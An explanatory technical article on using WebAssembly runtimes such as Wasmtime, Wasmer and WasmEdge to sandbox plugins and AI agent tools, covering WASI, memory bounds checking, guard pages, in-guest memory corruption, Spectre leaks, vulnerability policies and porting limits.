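# WebAssembly runtimes as sandboxes for plugins and AI agent tools

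## What WebAssembly runtimes are and why they are used to contain plugins and agent tools

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable instruction format. Compilers for languages such as C and Rust can produce it instead of machine code for one kind of processor, and the same file runs on any machine that has software to check and translate it. Web browsers were the first such software. A WebAssembly runtime does the same job outside the browser, either as a command-line program or as a library inside a larger application. Wasmtime, Wasmer and WasmEdge are three of the best known. The format has no instruction for opening a file or connecting to a network. A WebAssembly program can do these things only through functions that the software running it supplies, so developers use the runtimes as sandboxes to confine code they do not trust.

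Plugins are an established use of WebAssembly runtimes. *Wasmi 2.0* (Freyler, 2026) lists the typesetting system Typst and the terminal program Zellij among the applications whose plugin systems use Wasmi, a compact WebAssembly interpreter. Tools for AI agents pose much the same problem as plugins. An agent here is a language model that calls other programs, for instance to search a folder or query a database. Agents often get these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from programs called MCP servers.

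### What an ordinary plugin can reach

Suppose a developer wants an agent to read spreadsheets and installs an MCP server that converts them to text. Often a single package manager command downloads the server and its dependencies and starts it. The new process runs under the developer's own account, so although it needs only one spreadsheet, it can also open the developer's private keys, read passwords from environment variables and connect to any address on the internet. A malicious version can copy a key and send it away without exploiting a flaw in the operating system, because the system permits every step. A faulty version can also do harm by overwriting the wrong directory or mishandling a spreadsheet that an attacker has prepared.

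Even if the server's author is honest, a library it depends on may contain malicious code. In 2024 a contributor who had spent years earning trust hid a backdoor in XZ, a compression library that many Linux systems include. Bytecode Alliance's *The XZ Backdoor and Wasmtime* argues that finer sandboxing would strengthen defences against such attacks. The Bytecode Alliance maintains Wasmtime and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest. A compression library only needs to take in bytes and return bytes, so it can run without access to files or the network. A backdoor inside it can still corrupt the bytes it returns, but it can't read keys from files or send them over the network.

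Security engineers use the term ambient authority for the power a program has merely because of the account it runs under. The alternative is to give the program capabilities, which are handles that both name a resource and grant the right to use it. Ambient authority is like a plumber's master key to a block of flats, which would let the plumber enter the wrong flat by mistake or on purpose. Replacing it with a key that opens only flat 12 would keep the plumber out of the other flats in either case.

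*Security*, part of the documentation for WASI, WebAssembly's standard system interface, makes the same distinction between operating systems and WebAssembly. A Linux or Windows process can reach whatever its user can, unless someone adds a further sandbox, whereas a WebAssembly program starts with no access and gains only what the software running it grants.

### One module, from loading to its first call

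The program that embeds a runtime is the host, and the WebAssembly code it runs is the guest. Guest code arrives as a module, one unit of WebAssembly with a declared list of what it needs (its imports) and what it offers (its exports). Modules normally travel as binary files, but the format also has a text form, in which a complete module can be this short:

```
(module
  (import "host" "log" (func $log (param i32 i32)))
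  (memory (export "memory") 1)
  (data (i32.const 0) "hello")
  (func (export "run")
    i32.const 0
    i32.const 5
    call $log))
```

The import line declares a function `log` that takes two 32-bit integers and must be provided by the host. The next line requests one page of linear memory, a block of 65,536 bytes that the guest can read and write, with addresses starting at zero. The `data` line puts the five letters of "hello" at address 0. The module's own function, `run`, calls `log` with the numbers 0 and 5, which by agreement with the host means printing the five bytes that start at address 0.

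Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime 48.0.1*, the guide to Wasmtime's Rust library, shows how a host handles such a module, using an even smaller example that passes a single number. The host first creates an engine, which holds the compiler and its settings, and gives it the module. Before any guest code runs, the runtime checks that the module is well formed (for instance, that each call passes arguments of the right type) and translates it into machine code.

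Next the host fills in a linker, a table that matches import names to functions. It adds a host function under the names `host` and `log`. A host function is ordinary code in the host's language that the guest can call. The host also creates a store, which holds the guest's state and any data the host adds. In the Bytecode Alliance's example, this data is the number 4. The host function can read the data but the guest cannot, so a real host might record there which user a plugin is running for.

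The host then instantiates the module. The runtime looks up each import in the linker, connects it and allocates the linear memory. If the module also imported a function `delete_file` that the linker didn't define, instantiation would fail with an error before any guest code ran. The only outside function the guest can call is `log`. Wasmtime's *Security* states the general rule that an instance has no raw access to the operating system and can do only what its linked interfaces allow.

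Finally the host finds the export `run` and calls it. The guest runs until it calls `log`, which passes control to the host function. That function receives 0 and 5, copies five bytes out of the guest's linear memory and prints them. Because the host does the printing, it could have shortened the guest's chosen text or refused to print it.

If `run` instead tried to read address 70,000, past the end of its memory, the runtime would stop it at once. This stop, called a trap, reaches the host as an error from the call, so the host can discard the guest and carry on. The runtime applies this bounds check to the guest's own reads and writes, but a careless host function can still mishandle addresses the guest passes to it. A hostile guest might call `log` with 65,000 and 5,000, a range that runs past the end of its memory, and the host's side has to catch it. Wasmtime's *What is considered a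 security vulnerability?* warns embedders never to trust values from a guest blindly, even if they wrote the guest themselves.

A module can also work without imports. The introductory example in Wasmer's documentation adds one to 42 and returns 43. A malicious module in its place could return a wrong number, run forever or fill its memory, but it could not read the host's secret keys. Many plugins need little more, since they only turn one piece of text into another.

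### WASI and the Component Model

A tool needs a host function to read a file. If every host defined its own functions, a tool compiled for one host would fail on another. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions for files, sockets, clocks, random numbers and similar services. The host still controls which functions it supplies and what they can access.

WASI 0.1, also known as Preview 1 or P1, grew out of work that Mozilla announced in March 2019. It gives plain modules a small set of Unix-style file and system functions. For example, a module can import `fd_read` to read from an open file, but according to WASI, it can use that function only on resources the runtime gave it at the start. These are mainly preopens, which are directories the host opened in advance.

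WASI 0.2 followed in January 2024 and rebuilt the interface on components. A component is one or more modules packaged with typed interfaces. Functions in plain modules exchange only simple values such as numbers, so the `log` example has to pass even a five-letter word as an address and a length, and both sides must be written to interpret those two numbers the same way. The Component Model is a specification on top of core WebAssembly that addresses this limitation. According to *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (Gregory, 2026), it defines a type system, a language for writing interfaces, and rules for passing typed values between components that remain isolated from one another.

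Typed interfaces also help reviewers assess an unknown plugin. In WASI 0.2, each kind of access (files, network, environment variables, clocks, randomness) is a separate import, and a reviewer can read the list of imports from the component's file without running it. If a date formatter imports sockets, for example, the reviewer has reason to ask why. The list shows only the kinds of access, and the host still decides details such as which directory the component can access.

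WASI 0.3 is designed for asynchronous work, in which a program waits for several slow operations at once. The WASI Subgroup, which develops the standard, voted to ratify version 0.3.0, and the Bytecode Alliance announced it on 11 June 2026. According to *WASI 0.3 Launched* (Hayes and Wuyts, 2026), each component under 0.2 needed its own event loop, which waits for input and wakes the right task. These loops could not coordinate, so a component that used streams or other asynchronous functions could not be combined with others. In 0.3, the host runs one loop for all components. This should suit agent tools, many of which spend most of their time waiting for a server to answer.

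Version 0.3 also lets the host grant network access once for a component's whole "world", the full list of its imports and exports. In 0.2, the guest's code had to pass a network handle into every call that opened a connection or looked up an address. The host can withhold network access in either version.

Component Model 1.0 has not yet been released. It formally requires native support in at least two browser engines, as Gregory explained in June 2026, and WASI 1.0 will have to wait for it. The lack of a 1.0 release has a limited effect on someone building a sandbox now, because modules for WASI 0.1 and components for 0.2 still work. The largest planned change, a new convention for passing values between components, is due to arrive first as an option in a 0.3 release. Gregory also reports that Luke Wagner, who presented the plans for 1.0, compared the Component Model to the small core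 of an operating system, which is always present, and WASI to the services on top, any of which may be absent on a given device.

### Wasmtime, Wasmer and WasmEdge

Wasmtime comes from the Bytecode Alliance, a nonprofit. The Bytecode Alliance's *Introduction* describes it as both a command-line program and a library for embedding in a larger application. A plugin system needs the library. Wasmtime passes the official WebAssembly test suite and supports WASI and the Component Model. It has followed new standards closely, and NewReleases' *bytecodealliance/wasmtime v40.0.0* (2025) records work on WASI 0.3 six months before that standard was ratified. In July 2026, version 47 turned on garbage collection and exceptions by default, according to *GC and Exceptions in Wasmtime* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Modules written in languages that manage memory automatically previously had to include their own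 garbage collector, but can now use the runtime's. Wasmtime's *Release Process* schedules a new major version every month, with two months of support for most versions and two years for every twelfth. The newest version on 4 December 2026 was 51.0.1, according to *Cranelift* (2026), a notice about Wasmtime's compiler from the security firm OffSeq.

Wasmer is made by a company of the same name, which Syrus Akbary founded and runs. The company presents it as a way to run whole applications in lightweight containers. According to heise's *WebAssembly*, it can run in the browser, inside a program in another language, or alone on a server. Wasmer's README says that programs have no access to files, network or environment variables unless someone enables it. The standards it lists are WASI, the older Emscripten interface and WASIX, Wasmer's own extension of WASI, which adds more of the functions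 that Unix programs expect. It does not list the Component Model. Much recent work has gone into running existing software. Liška (2026) announced version 7.0 in January in *Wasmer 7*. That version completed WASIX support for dynamic linking (loading libraries while a program runs) and added an experimental interface for asynchronous functions. Wasmer has since reached at least version 7.4.1 (NewReleases, *wasmerio/wasmer v7.4.1*).

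WasmEdge belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects. CNCF accepted it in April 2021 at its "Sandbox" level, a label for young projects that has nothing to do with isolation. The company Second State plays a leading part in the project, and its *WasmEdge at OSSummit Korea and KubeCon NA 2025* (2025) introduces one of its staff as a founding member of WasmEdge. WasmEdge is mainly used for small services in the cloud and on edge devices, which are computers close to where data is produced. Its README prominently features LlamaEdge, a framework for running language and speech models on top of the runtime, so the model itself may run on WebAssembly, not only the tools it calls. In spring 2026, WasmEdge was behind Wasmtime in supporting the newer standards. NewReleases' *WasmEdge 0.17.0-alpha.1* (2026), from March, shows developers still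 writing basic parts of the Component Model. In May the newest stable version was 0.16.3, and a candidate for 0.17.0 was being tested, according to NewReleases' *WasmEdge 0.16.1* (2026). For plugins that will be distributed as components, it is worth testing them on WasmEdge before committing to it.

### Hostile guest, trusted host

In the threat model for these sandboxes, the host program and the runtime are trusted, but the guest's code may be hostile. Its author may have written it as an attack, or an attacker may have taken control of a benign guest by feeding it a malformed file.

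Wasmtime's developers treat any sandbox escape as a vulnerability, meaning any flaw that lets a guest read, write or run something outside what it was given. Their examples include reading beyond the guest's memory, opening files outside the directories it received and using a WASI resource without the matching capability. They also count it as a vulnerability if a running guest can crash the host or enter a loop that the host cannot interrupt. They class a module that makes the compiler hang as an ordinary bug, so a host that compiles untrusted modules has to set its own limit on compilation.

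Wrong results that stay inside the sandbox do not count as runtime vulnerabilities. For example, a spreadsheet parser written in C can corrupt its own linear memory while parsing a malicious file, then return whatever text the attacker wants. The runtime also does not restrict how a guest uses access it has been granted, so a mail tool that is allowed to read the inbox and connect to any server can forward the emails it reads.

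Trusting a runtime means trusting the people who write it and the correctness of their code. The account behind the XZ backdoor had also contributed to Wasmtime, but only a single change to a documentation file, which the Bytecode Alliance reviewed and found harmless. Correctness is the larger concern. The WASI project describes its sandboxing as stronger than the usual isolation between operating-system processes because a guest gets only the permissions the host grants, however many the host itself has. This comparison covers permissions but says little about the strength of the barrier. The operating system's kernel keeps one process out of another's memory, whereas a guest normally runs inside the host's own process, where the runtime has to contain it. *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime* (2022) acknowledges that the guarantees hold only if the runtime's implementation is correct.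 If it isn't, an escaped guest may gain access to everything the host process can reach, which can include private keys when an agent runs on a developer's laptop.

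## How a runtime keeps a module inside its own memory

The guest and host share a process, so the runtime has to confine the guest through the machine code it produces. It first rejects modules that break the format's rules, then translates every memory access and function call so that the guest stays within its own memory and code.

### Validation before running

Under the WebAssembly core standard (W3C, 2025), a runtime decodes a module and then validates it before running it. Validation is mainly type checking. WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack of operands and put their results back on it, so an instruction that adds two 32-bit integers is valid only where the top two operands are 32-bit integers. If an instruction would take an operand from an empty stack, the runtime rejects the whole module. The runtime can find these errors without running the code because the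 standard's rules fix the number and types of operands at each point in a program.

The rules also restrict where code can jump. Native machine code can jump to almost any address, even into the middle of an instruction. WebAssembly code consists of nested blocks, and a branch can go only to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. A guest therefore can't skip a safety check by jumping to the instruction after it.

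WasmEdge marks each module that passes validation and refuses to start one without the mark, according to dm4's *WasmEdge Security Self-assessment*. Validation only ensures that the protections described below will apply to the module. A module that deletes every file it can reach may still be valid, so the document goes too far in crediting validation with keeping out malicious instructions.

### Memory access and the bounds check

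Each instruction that reads or writes memory combines two numbers. The guest computes the first, the index, as it runs. The second is a constant offset inside the instruction itself. If the index gives the start of a customer record, for example, an offset of 8 selects the field eight bytes in. The runtime adds both numbers to the base, the address in the host's process where the guest's linear memory begins:

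host address = base + index + offset

The guest never sees the base. An access to *n* bytes in a memory of *L* bytes is within bounds if

index + offset + *n* ≤ *L*

and otherwise the guest traps. Take a memory of 16 pages. Each page has 65,536 bytes, so the memory holds 1,048,576 bytes, with addresses from 0 to 1,048,575. A four-byte read at 1,048,572 touches the last four bytes and succeeds. At 1,048,573, the same read would need byte 1,048,576, which does not exist, so it traps even though three of its four bytes are valid.

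The runtime must also avoid overflow when it adds the offset to the index. The largest 32-bit index is 4,294,967,295. If the runtime added an offset of 8 to it in 32-bit arithmetic, the sum would wrap around to 7 and pass the bounds check. The standard therefore defines the sum as a 33-bit number, with a maximum of (2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2, just below 8 GiB. This means a guest can try to access addresses up to about twice the 4 GiB maximum size of a 32-bit memory.

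The direct way to enforce the rule is to insert a check before each access. The machine code fetches the memory's current size, compares the address with it, and jumps to a trap if the address is too high. Programs access memory so often that these checks slow them down by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, according to Wasmtime's tuning guide.

### Guard pages in place of checks

On a 64-bit machine, the runtime can usually leave this work to the processor. When it creates the 16-page memory, it reserves 8 GiB of consecutive addresses but makes only the first 1,048,576 bytes accessible. The rest are called guard pages. Reserving addresses uses almost no physical memory. Index plus offset is always below 8 GiB, so every guest access starts in either the guest's own memory or a guard page.

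The read at 1,048,573 now hits the first guard page. The processor raises a fault, which the operating system passes to the runtime as a signal. According to *Performant Bounds Checking for 64-Bit WebAssembly* (Döllerer and Engelke, 2024), the runtime's signal handler then confirms that the fault came from the reserved region before stopping the guest and reporting a trap. Processors check page permissions on every access anyway, so guard pages add no overhead to valid accesses.

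Many runtimes reserve less than 8 GiB. Wasmtime can omit bounds checks if it reserves 4 GiB for the index and adds a guard region at least as large as the instruction's constant offset. Large offsets are so rare that a 32 MiB guard gives almost the full benefit. Firefox's WebAssembly engine uses a slightly larger guard and checks bigger offsets explicitly, according to SpiderMonkey's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025).

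This method uses a lot of address space. A process on a typical 64-bit machine has 48-bit addresses, enough for at most 32,768 reservations of 8 GiB. That is plenty for a laptop running ten tools, but a Wasmtime developer noted in Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2023) that reservations can limit how many instances a system runs at once. Guard pages also work only if the guest's memory ends exactly where an operating system page ends. Sudo points out that a proposal for custom page sizes would break this assumption, and that many embedded devices have no virtual memory at all. In those cases the runtime must use explicit checks instead.

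Wasmtime also places 2 GB of inaccessible addresses before the module's memory by default. Correctly compiled code can never reach them, but a compiler bug might make code treat a large offset as negative and read from before the memory. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35186* describes a 2026 flaw in Winch, Wasmtime's alternative compiler, that could expose up to 16 bytes before the memory. If those addresses are inaccessible, the host process crashes instead of leaking the bytes.

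### Why 64-bit memories are slower

Programs that need more than 4 GiB use 64-bit memories, which are indexed by 64-bit numbers. Such an index can reach any address in the process, and a runtime cannot reserve enough address space to cover every possible index. Runtimes therefore go back to explicit bounds checks, and SpiderMonkey's developers found that programs ran between 10% and more than 100% slower than in 32-bit mode.

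Döllerer and Engelke measured an average overhead of 109.8% for explicit checks in the database system Umbra, compared with no checking. They reduced it to 12.7% with a second set of guard pages. In their design, one small page stands for each GiB of possible guest memory. Before each access, the guest's machine code reads a byte from the small page for that GiB. If the runtime has not set up that part of the memory, the read faults. Otherwise the access proceeds and reaches either valid memory or an ordinary guard page. The small pages take up 64 TiB of addresses in the main configuration, a quarter of a 48-bit address space, although other settings need far less.

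Explicit checks also create more opportunities for compiler bugs. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* describes a 2026 flaw on 64-bit Arm processors in which Wasmtime's compiled code could check one address and then access another. The flaw did not affect 32-bit memories, so if each of a host's plugins fits in 4 GiB, the host has good reason to reject 64-bit memories.

### Calls and return addresses

A guest that could call any address could jump into the host's code without breaking the memory rules. For a direct call, which names a fixed function, the runtime checks the argument types during validation. Programs also make indirect calls, where they choose the function while running, as C programs do through function pointers. In WebAssembly, such a pointer is a position in a table of functions, so the guest never handles a machine address.

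Suppose position 0 of the table holds a function that takes one integer, position 1 holds a function that takes two, and position 2 is empty. An indirect call that expects a function of two integers succeeds at position 1. It traps at position 0 because the type is wrong, at position 2 because there is nothing to call, and at position 3 because that is past the end of the table.

WebAssembly also protects return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function finishes. In a native C program, they are on the same stack as the program's arrays, so a write past the end of an array can replace one and redirect the program. A WebAssembly runtime keeps return addresses outside linear memory, and WebAssembly has no instruction that can read or write them. Wasmtime's *Security* concludes that traditional attacks on return addresses are impossible. The same rules can speed up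 switches between host and guest. According to *Isolation Without Taxation* (2021), typed calls and protected stack frames meet its conditions for making these switches with almost no overhead.

### Corruption inside the guest

These measures protect the host from the guest but do little to protect the guest from its own bugs. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) found that some C programs become easier to attack when compiled to WebAssembly.

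The variables that the runtime protects have no address and hold only simple values such as numbers. Arrays, text and any variable whose address a C program takes must go into linear memory, so the compiler builds a second, unprotected stack there. In the programs that Lehmann and colleagues collected, a third of all functions used this second stack. The heap, which holds data the program allocates as it runs, and the program's constants share the same linear memory.

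Linear memory lacks several of the defences that native programs have against overflows. Operating systems leave inaccessible gaps between memory regions, mark constants as read-only and place the regions at random addresses. Compilers add values called stack canaries next to buffers, and the program checks that these values are unchanged before a function returns. In linear memory, every byte is writable and the layout is predictable, so an overflow on the stack can silently change a constant or data on the heap.

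Suppose a spreadsheet converter written in C is allowed to write to one folder of reports. An overlong cell in a malicious spreadsheet could overwrite the output file's name in memory and make the converter replace last month's report with the attacker's text. If the host also gave the converter a function for sending email, the attacker could misuse that too.

The type check on indirect calls gives only partial protection. WebAssembly has few types, and pointers, lengths and characters are all 32-bit integers, so many unrelated functions have the same type. Lehmann and colleagues found that indirect calls whose target comes from linear memory could reach about half of the functions in their sample. An attacker who changes a function pointer may therefore be able to make the program call a different function of the same type.

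Their measurements come from the compilers of 2020, but the design has not changed. *Walma* (2026) still describes linear memory as one array that mixes stack, heap and constants. It also warns of attacks that change only data, such as a variable that records whether a user has permission, while the program follows one of its normal paths. *WADE* (2026) lists writable constants and missing stack canaries among the remaining weaknesses. Linear memory prevents only those buffer overflows that would leave the guest's memory, although dm4's assessment of WasmEdge presents it as preventing buffer overflows in general.

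*An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications* (2026) found in experiments that buffer overflows were fairly easy to exploit, even without the source code. Bugs in which a program used memory after freeing it were harder to exploit, and modules often crashed before an attack could succeed. Some programs also include a memory allocator that keeps its own records in linear memory, which gives attackers another target. *The Promise and Pitfalls of WebAssembly* (2025) identified such an allocator in 338 of 4,606 valid modules.

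Researchers have tried to restore the missing defences. *Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* (2026) presents a tool that adds canaries and a randomised layout to existing modules. The canaries look more promising than the randomised layout, since Lehmann and colleagues doubted that 32-bit addresses leave enough room for strong randomisation. *Cage* (2024) instead requires a processor that can tag regions of memory and detect pointers with the wrong tag.

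A host can limit damage by preferring tools written in memory-safe languages such as Rust and by creating a fresh instance for each task. The Bytecode Alliance (2022) recommends disposable instances because they prevent a malicious input to one task from affecting the next. Text from a guest can also be dangerous, because some terminals obey control sequences hidden in text and may even run commands from them. Wasmtime makes these sequences harmless when a guest prints to a terminal.

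### Leaks through speculative execution

Data can still leak past a correct bounds check because, to save time, a processor guesses which way a branch will go and runs ahead before the branch condition has been computed. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor to guess wrongly, so that it briefly runs past a check and reads secret data. The attacker then times later memory accesses to work out what the data was. No trap occurs, because the processor discards the forbidden read along with the other results of the wrong guess.

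*Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated Spectre attacks on Lucet, a runtime built on Cranelift, the compiler Wasmtime also uses. A malicious guest can make its own code read outside its sandbox while the processor is acting on a wrong prediction. It can also disturb the processor's predictions so that another guest or the host leaks its own secrets.

To defend against Spectre attacks, Wasmtime adds protective code to indirect calls and multi-way branches, which choose their destination at run time. It also protects memory bounds checks when it uses explicit ones. Guard pages leave no bounds check for the processor to mispredict, but Disselkoen and colleagues point out that an attacker may still steer the processor's prediction into the middle of an instruction, where it briefly runs instructions the compiler did not generate. Wasmtime's developers call their mitigations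 basic. In Bytecode Alliance's *git-wasmtime* (2022), a contributor concluded that the only efficient defence against one Spectre variant on 64-bit Arm was an extension to the processor architecture.

Stronger protection in software can slow programs considerably. Disselkoen and colleagues tested fences, which are instructions that make the processor wait instead of guessing. Programs took 1.8 to 7.3 times as long with fences, and 7.3 to 19.6 times as long with a fence before every memory read. Their compiler, Swivel, rearranges the code so that wrong guesses stay inside the sandbox. The versions that use randomisation to make the attacks harder added at most 10.3% to running time, while those that rule the attacks out added 3.3% to 240.2%, depending on the program and the hardware.

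The Bytecode Alliance considers taking away the guest's clock a weak defense. The attacker has to measure time, but can turn many other things into timers. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) studies attacks that rely on timers outside the attacked machine to target cloud services.

Running each guest in its own process keeps other programs' secrets out of the guest's address space, but the guest may still influence the processor's predictions for a victim in another process. According to *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Google gave up on defending against Spectre within one process and gave each website origin its own process in Chrome. Cloudflare, by contrast, keeps many customers' code in one process and has added memory protection keys, a processor feature that blocks access to chosen regions of memory.

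The W3C standard lets whoever embeds the runtime decide whether to defend against Spectre. WasmEdge's developers treat side-channel attacks, which include Spectre, as out of scope, and *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024) found no Spectre mitigations in WasmEdge's code or documentation. The risk is probably small for a converter that runs briefly on a laptop without network access, since an attacker would need time to measure and a way to send out the result. The risk is much greater for a service that runs strangers' plugins beside other customers' secrets.

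### What the developers promise to fix

Wasmtime's full policy on vulnerabilities separates flaws that appear while the runtime compiles a module from flaws that appear while the guest runs:

| Failure | During compilation | While the guest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guest escapes the sandbox | Does not arise | Vulnerability |
| Runtime misuses the host's memory | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| Crash, endless loop or exhausted memory | Ordinary bug | Vulnerability |
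| Wrong value or unjustified trap, inside the sandbox | Does not arise | Ordinary bug |

Memory errors count as security flaws even during compilation, because the compiler runs with the host's full powers and a malicious module could attack it. Flaws in the compiler's output count if they let the module escape the sandbox. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) includes two flaws of this second kind, both rated "critical".

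A wrong value can still seriously affect the user. Wasmtime's policy gives the example of a miscalculation that corrupts the guest's own record of free memory, so even a guest written in a memory-safe language could suffer the kind of memory corruption seen in C programs. If a plugin checks digital signatures, one wrong result could make the host accept a forged file.

The promise also covers only platforms and features in tier 1, Wasmtime's highest level of support, so anyone who relies on it should check that their processor type and every optional feature they enable are in that tier.

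Wasmer and WasmEdge publish less. In November 2024, Wasmer's *Security Policy* listed supported versions and an address for reports but did not define what counts as a vulnerability. Wasmer has treated at least one clear escape as a security flaw. OSV's *Wasmer filesystem sandbox not enforced* (2023) records a high-severity advisory for a bug that let guests reach files outside the sandbox.

WasmEdge's developers promise to acknowledge a vulnerability report within 24 hours and aim to release a fix within 90 days. They accept responsibility for denial of service only when the engine's design causes it, not when a heavy program overloads a small device. Their self-assessment has no itemised list like Wasmtime's, and CNCF's *WasmEdge TAG-Security Security Assessment* says the project could explain its security limitations better to users. Someone who finds that a guest can crash the host can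 therefore expect a security fix from Wasmtime on a tier 1 platform, but would have to ask Wasmer's or WasmEdge's developers how they would classify the bug.

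## Deciding whether a program can run as WebAssembly

A WebAssembly runtime can sandbox only programs it can load, and most existing software is not WebAssembly. For example, a developer may want an agent to use a command-line tool that exists only as a Linux executable. The file contains instructions for one kind of processor, so the runtime rejects it while decoding. The tool also relies on system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, and WebAssembly has no instruction for making them. The runtime can't run the executable's code directly, because its memory protections work only in machine code it has produced itself.

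That leaves three options. A developer who has the source code can recompile it. A script needs only an interpreter that runs as WebAssembly. For a native binary without source code, the module has to include an emulator, which imitates a processor and treats the original instructions as data. The right choice depends mostly on which operating system features the program uses.

### Processes, threads and signals

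Many programs start other programs, as when a build tool calls a compiler or git opens a text editor. None of the active proposals listed in WASI's *Releases* covers starting a process. A guest in Wasmtime can start one only if the host supplies a function for it. WasmEdge has a plug-in, introduced in Second State's *WasmEdge 0.10.0 release*, that lets guests call operating system commands. Those commands are native programs that run outside the sandbox, so a host that installs the plug-in restores much of the ambient authority that the sandbox removed.

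Wasmer's WASI extension, WASIX, lets a program start new processes inside the sandbox. According to WASIX, a program can copy itself (`fork`), start another program (`exec`) and wait for it to finish. WASIX's *Non-Invasive extensions added to WASI* also includes pipes, which carry data between programs. The other program must also be compiled to WebAssembly, so a shell script that calls `grep` needs a WebAssembly build of `grep`.

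Programs use threads either to wait for several slow operations at once or to compute on several processor cores. WASI 0.3 handles waiting without threads, as *The Async Component Model* (Bratschi-Kaye, 2026) describes step by step. For example, a tool that fetches ten web pages calls an asynchronous function ten times. Each call that can't finish immediately returns a status code and a number that identifies the unfinished work. The tool puts these numbers into a "waitable set" and pauses until one of the calls makes progress. As of WASI 0.3.3, it pauses by returning to the host, which calls it back later. No release yet includes another method, in which the host saves the tool's whole stack and resumes it.

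Application developers should rarely see these details, because each language's tools can hide them. In the Go example in Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3*, the code appears to wait for each write, but Go's runtime pauses only that goroutine (a lightweight thread) while the rest of the program continues.

Computing on several cores is harder in Wasmtime. Ordinary threads need a shared linear memory, and Wasmtime's *Wasm Proposals* puts threads in the second tier of support. Shared memories don't work well with the settings that limit a guest's resources, which is a serious gap in a sandbox. Wasmtime also documented an experimental version of an older interface for starting threads, in which a trap in one thread ended the entire process, so a hostile plugin could have shut down its host. In May 2026 the Wasmtime developer alexcrichton announced a plan to remove that interface in version 47 (*PR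 #13264 Warn about CLI usage of wasi-common*).

Under WASI's roadmap, cooperative threads will come first and preemptive ones later. Cooperative threads switch only when the running thread yields control. They make it easier to port existing programs but do not speed up computation. According to *wasm32-wasip3*, the guide to compiling Rust for WASI 0.3, starting a thread still returned an error as of 3 September 2026, but support for cooperative threads was expected by the end of the year.

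WASIX already supports pthreads, the standard Unix interface for threads. Akbary explains in *Dynamic linking in WebAssembly with WASIX* that Wasmer creates a new instance of the module for each thread and has them all share one linear memory.

Signals are notices that an operating system sends to a process, for example when the user presses Ctrl-C. WASIX supports them, but WASI has no proposal for them. Few plugins need signals, since the host can stop a guest by other means.

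### Shared libraries and generated code

Python packages such as NumPy contain compiled C code in shared libraries, which the interpreter loads when a script imports the package. Before WASIX supported loading such libraries, Python programs running on it could use only packages written entirely in Python.

When a script imports NumPy under WASIX, the interpreter calls the runtime to load the library. The library is a separate WebAssembly module, and its file specifies how much memory its fixed data needs. The runtime reserves that much in the interpreter's linear memory and passes the starting address to the library. If that address is 1,000,000, data at position 42 in the library is at address 1,000,042. When the interpreter looks up a function in the library, the runtime adds the function to the table for indirect calls so that the interpreter can call it.

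An interpreter can load a library into its own memory only if the library was compiled with a setting that lets it run at any position in memory, which ordinary modules are not. The two then share all their memory, so a bug in an image library, for example, can corrupt the interpreter's data. Two components would normally have separate memories.

Threads complicate loading further. Each thread has its own table of functions and its own instance of the interpreter and every library, so an interpreter with 19 libraries and 8 threads needs 160 instances (20 per thread). When one thread loads a library, all the others must stop and load it too. They check for the request only when they next make a system call, so if one thread is running a long calculation, the whole program waits for it.

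Programs for Wasmtime usually combine their libraries at build time. The Component Model's specification allows dynamic linking, but a commenter on Hacker News wrote in June 2026 that no released runtime had implemented it.

Some programs generate machine code while they run, as the JavaScript engine in Node.js does to speed up scripts. A WebAssembly guest can write such code into linear memory but can't run it, because WebAssembly keeps executable code elsewhere. Programs that can fall back on an interpreter still work, but more slowly. In February 2026, Akbary wrote that the WASIX versions of Python, PHP and the JavaScript runtime WinterJS all worked this way. Wasmer was considering whether a guest could instead generate a new WebAssembly module and have the runtime load it as a library.

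### Sockets, graphics processors and large memories

WASI 0.2 and 0.3 support TCP and UDP connections and name lookups, but WASI 0.1 cannot open new connections. The standard leaves out Unix-domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. These sockets can carry user credentials, and according to an explanation from WASI, the concept of users does not fit the standard. A tool that uses these sockets to reach a local database or key manager needs changes before it will run.

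WasmEdge has had its own socket support since version 0.8.2 (Second State, *WasmEdge 0.9.1 release*), well before WASI 0.2 made sockets standard. A module that uses WasmEdge's socket functions will not start on a runtime that doesn't define them. WASIX has the same drawback, though it offers more, including multicast and raw sockets.

A guest can't load a graphics driver, so the host must provide access to the graphics processor. Two suitable interfaces are in phase 2 of WASI's process, in which developers build prototypes: WebGPU, for graphics and general computation, and wasi-nn, for running trained models. wasmCloud's *WASI WebGPU Demo, Train Release Model, HTTP Reuse & NATS Interface Proposal* (2026) records Colin Murphy demonstrating the WebGPU interface on a community call in April 2026. Neither interface helps a program written directly for Nvidia's CUDA software unless someone rewrites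 the CUDA code.

WasmEdge puts much of its effort into wasi-nn. A test release from WasmEdge (2025) updated the wasi-nn plug-in's copy of llama.cpp, a native engine for language models, and added support for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Wasmtime gives wasi-nn a low tier of support, and Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 27.0* added a PyTorch backend that embedders must enable when they build the runtime. In both, the guest sends inputs and receives results, while native code outside the sandbox runs the model. A malicious model file that exploits a flaw in llama.cpp would therefore attack the host directly.

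Programs that need more than 4 GiB of memory can use 64-bit memories, which Wasmtime has enabled by default for plain modules since the Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime v30.0.0*. Its support for them in components is incomplete and off by default. WasmEdge's developers added the official tests for 64-bit memories to a test version in March 2026, according to NewReleases. WASIX's Python packages use 32-bit memories, so a Python script in Wasmer is limited to 4 GiB of memory.

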